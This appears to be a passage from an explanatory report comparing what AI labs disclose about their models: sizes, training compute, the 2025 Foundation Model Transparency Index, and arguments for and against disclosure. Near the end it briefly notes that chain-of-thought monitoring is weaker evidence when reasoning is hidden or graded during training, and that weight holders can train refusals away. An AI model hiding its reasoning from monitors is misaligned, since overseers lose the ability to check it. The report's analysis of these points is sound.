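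| xAI Grok 4 (Aug 2025) | 3T (S) | U | U | Cluster of 200,000 GPUs (S) | Kinds (S) | SFT and RL, no amounts (S) |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | U | U | Over 10T (S) | Over 100,000 GPUs (S) | Kinds (S) | RL, no amounts (S) |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | U | U | U | "TPUs" (S) | Kinds (S) | SFT and RL, no amounts (S) |
| Meta Muse Spark (Apr 2026) | U | U | A size band (S) | U | Kinds (S) | U |
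| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov 2026) | U | U | U | U | Kinds (S) | A goal only (S) |

The rows for Alibaba, xAI and Google describe models from 2025, so those companies may disclose more or less about their newest ones. Some figures come from outside the model's main document. Astra's token band comes from the EU form, and its GPU count comes from what OpenAI told reporters. Grok 4's parameter count of 3 trillion comes from a remark by Elon Musk. xAI's model card for Grok 4 lists human feedback, automatically checkable rewards and grading by other models as sources of reward in RL, which is more detail than Anthropic gives for Fable 5.2.

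### Three recent open-weight models

A figure listed as undisclosed can be published within weeks. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave the total of 2.8 trillion parameters and left further details to a later technical report, so DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the active parameter count as undisclosed. Moonshot's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, now gives that count as 104 billion.

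The card has enough detail to check both sizes at once. K3 has 92 layers with experts, and each has 896 routed experts, of which a token uses 16. The total and active counts should therefore differ by the 880 experts per layer that a token skips. K3 first compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to these experts, so each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters:

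92 layers × 880 experts × 33 million ≈ 2.67 trillion

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives more precise sizes of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion, which differ by 2.68 trillion. The figures agree. Missing the compression step and using 7,168 would give 5.3 trillion, almost twice the size of the whole model.

Readers can't work out K3's token count from its weights. For its predecessor, *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Training K3 on the same number of tokens would use 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and training it on more than 16 trillion would exceed the threshold. Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but this compares improvement for a given amount of compute, so it doesn't help determine the token count.

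Amazon's announcement of its first open-weight language model, Ergo, consists mostly of benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active. The download size supports the total. TrustList's *Ergo launch* (2026) lists the 16-bit version at 2.22 terabytes, which is 1.11 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The 4-bit version takes up 626 gigabytes, which would be 1.25 trillion parameters at half a byte each. That estimate is too high because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model are probably stored at higher precision.

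The hardware figures for Mistral Large 4 allow a rough estimate of its training compute. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs for roughly two months. Sixty days at 20% to 35% of the chips' maximum speed gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be enough to train the model's 49 billion active parameters on 35 to 62 trillion tokens. If Mistral spent part of the two months on post-training, the pretraining count would be lower.

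Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October. It released the weights for a second version later that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Between the two releases, Mistral ran three more weeks of RL, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The headline size stayed at 1 trillion parameters.

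### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point:

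- 34 on the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute
- 30 on the model itself, including its design, risks and release
- 36 on how people use it and what the company does about problems

Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its scores, and the changes that followed raised scores by almost ten points on average.

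An answer has to be specific to earn a point. For the indicator on the five largest sources of licensed data, Amazon replied that it used licensed data and had announced an agreement with the New York Times. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives that answer zero. However, a company can sometimes earn a point without publishing a figure. If it rents its computers, for example, it can earn the point for energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

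The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The table gives selected results as percentages of the available points. "Data properties" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and outside access to it. "Model information" covers a model's size and architecture, the models it was built from, and the time and compute needed to run it.

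| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Risks | Safety measures in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 20 | 44 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 22 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
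| OpenAI o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| xAI Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 | 38 | 32 | 37 |

Only five companies disclosed the size of their training data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero for model information.

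The overall score is a poor guide for someone who wants to know how a model was built. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, although DeepSeek did far better on compute and model information. Anthropic's higher total came from points for safety measures, rules for users and monitoring after release.

### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from older ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

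The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition added four: Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large. That still isn't a like-for-like comparison, because five of the 14 companies in the 2024 average weren't in the 2025 edition.

Companies also put less effort into reporting in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with help from an AI agent. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher because they can disclose information that isn't public elsewhere.

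Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it gave no such figure in 2025, and a change in scoring can't explain that. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37, while IBM's and Writer's rose. The safest conclusion is that several large companies became less open, but the two averages can't show by how much.

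Stanford CRFM's page still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, so there are no scores yet for Astra, Ergo or Kimi K3.

### Open weights and closed safety reports

In the first table, every open-weight model has both a total and an active parameter count, and no closed model does. The difference depends more on what a company releases than on its attitude. Amazon scored zero for model information in 2025, when its flagship, Nova Premier, was closed. A year later it released Ergo's weights, and the parameter counts and number of experts became public. Mistral also scored zero for its closed Medium 3, but anyone can count the parameters in Large 4 because its weights are open.

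Labs that release a model's weights often disclose little about its training data. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data for Mistral Large 3, although the weights are on Hugging Face. The index's entry should be read with some care, since its "model card" link leads to a MiniMax model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller releases, such as OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, are rare, and their makers aren't competing for the same customers.

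Open-weight developers averaged about 50 in the Transparency Index, compared with 35 for closed ones. That lead depends on IBM and AI21 Labs, because the other three open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30.

The pattern reverses on safety, where OpenAI and Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safety measures in the model and Meta and Alibaba earned none. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results when they released them.

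A closed lab probably discloses more about safety partly because it runs the model on its own computers and can add filters or block users, so it has more safety measures to describe. It also has to persuade business customers and governments that a system they can't inspect is safe. An open-weight developer probably discloses more about architecture because other people need those details to run its model efficiently. A company can disclose both, as IBM did when it released its weights and scored at least 80% in every category in the table.

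### Reasons for withholding

Companies rarely explain each omission, but they and the Index's researchers have given several reasons.

Competition is the most obvious reason for withholding details, and OpenAI cited it when it stopped disclosing architectural details with GPT-4. The argument is strongest for the data mix and new methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a parameter count, which a rival couldn't use to work out how to train the model. But the number of active parameters would help competitors and customers estimate what the model costs to run, and therefore how much profit the company makes on each token. This gives the company a real commercial reason for secrecy, though the public shouldn't give it much weight.

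Other companies have disclosed more without any obvious harm. Writer, whose flagship model is closed, put the cost of its models at $7 million to $8 million. IBM estimated that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Neither company sells a frontier model, so they have less to protect than OpenAI. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are better examples because they compete near the frontier and published token counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 that the weights alone would not have revealed.

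**Misuse** is a concern if details of a powerful model would help someone build a dangerous one. Someone who learns that a model has 2 trillion parameters still needs the chips, data and skill to train it. Post-training recipes are more useful to them, because they can be cheap to apply to an existing open-weight model. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with $294,000 worth of compute. The misuse argument therefore supports keeping some methods private, but it does little to justify leaving out basic sizes.

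Copyright suits give companies a reason to say little about their training data, since a list of datasets could become evidence against them. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion and argue that the ongoing lawsuits discourage openness. But this legal risk is a weak argument for letting companies keep the list secret, because the people the list would help may have a valid claim. The argument also doesn't apply to parameter counts or total tokens, which don't identify anyone's work.

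Google has argued on security grounds that details about datasets could help attackers. Companies may also fear that describing their defences would help thieves steal the weights. Yet eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, told the Index how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues point out that these two companies cite security to justify secrecy elsewhere, so they evidently think some descriptions of their defences are safe to publish.

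Nine companies that the Index contacted declined to take part or didn't give a report for more ordinary reasons.

Two companies never replied and seven declined. One declined because its team was too busy, and another because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

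### Reasons for disclosing

Disclosure can help outsiders check a company's claims. If the training data included the test questions, a model's score overstates its ability, and only someone with access to the data can measure the overlap. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

A company can have its claims checked privately by showing its data or parameter count to a regulator or an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, and the EU already requires some of this. Private checking is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets, but everyone else has to trust a checker who may not be allowed to explain what they found. Regulators also have little reason to spend time checking whether a benchmark score is inflated.

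Rights holders want to know whether a particular work, such as a book, is in the training data. Neither a total of 33 trillion tokens nor a list of "kinds" of data shows this. They need data they can search, as with OLMo 3, or a company that answers individual requests. Companies reply that they can't publish text they don't own, which is true, but they could publish a list of sources or let people search for titles without releasing the text. This argument doesn't support publishing architectural details such as the number of layers.

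Safety is the argument for disclosure that applies most directly to architecture and training. Closed labs can also answer it most easily, because they already publish hundreds of pages of safety tests.

### Do architecture and token counts matter for safety?

A supporter of relying on tests would say that people are harmed by what a model does, whatever its size. There is good evidence that a well-documented model isn't necessarily a safe one. Mistral tested how often several open-weight models refused harmful requests about hacking:

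| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

DeepSeek described how it built V4-Pro in more detail than almost any other company, but nobody could have predicted the 51% result from the model's parameters or training tokens. Mistral chose the test and came first in it, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Anyone with the weights can train a model to refuse less, and a test of the original version doesn't measure that.

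Reported scores for the same model on the same test can differ between labs. Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon (2026) reports 30.1% in its Ergo announcement. Amazon may have used different settings or the earlier preview, which scored 28%. Safety test results can vary in the same way, so a result is hard to use without details of how the tester got it.

How a model was built can also affect how strong the evidence from a safety test is. A chain of thought with no signs of misbehavior can be weaker evidence of safety if the model has looped layers or was trained with graders that read its chain of thought, and a reader can't tell this from the test result alone.

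Training compute also matters because the EU's compute threshold applies even if no test has found anything dangerous. Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, while there is still time to plan tests. If labs published their compute figures, outsiders could see which models are near the threshold.

The exact token count is the least useful detail to a safety reviewer. Knowing that Astra was trained on 40 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would help with little beyond estimating compute. A parameter count is slightly more useful, also mainly for estimating compute. A reviewer would benefit most from knowing whether the architecture hides more of the reasoning, what the graders saw and rewarded, and how much the training data overlapped with the tests.

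A lab could disclose most of these without giving away its recipe. Jakub Pachocki's statement about the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, for example, was relevant to monitoring but didn't reveal the number of layers. OpenAI's figure for how often a grader could read GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning was also useful, even without a figure for the total amount of RL.
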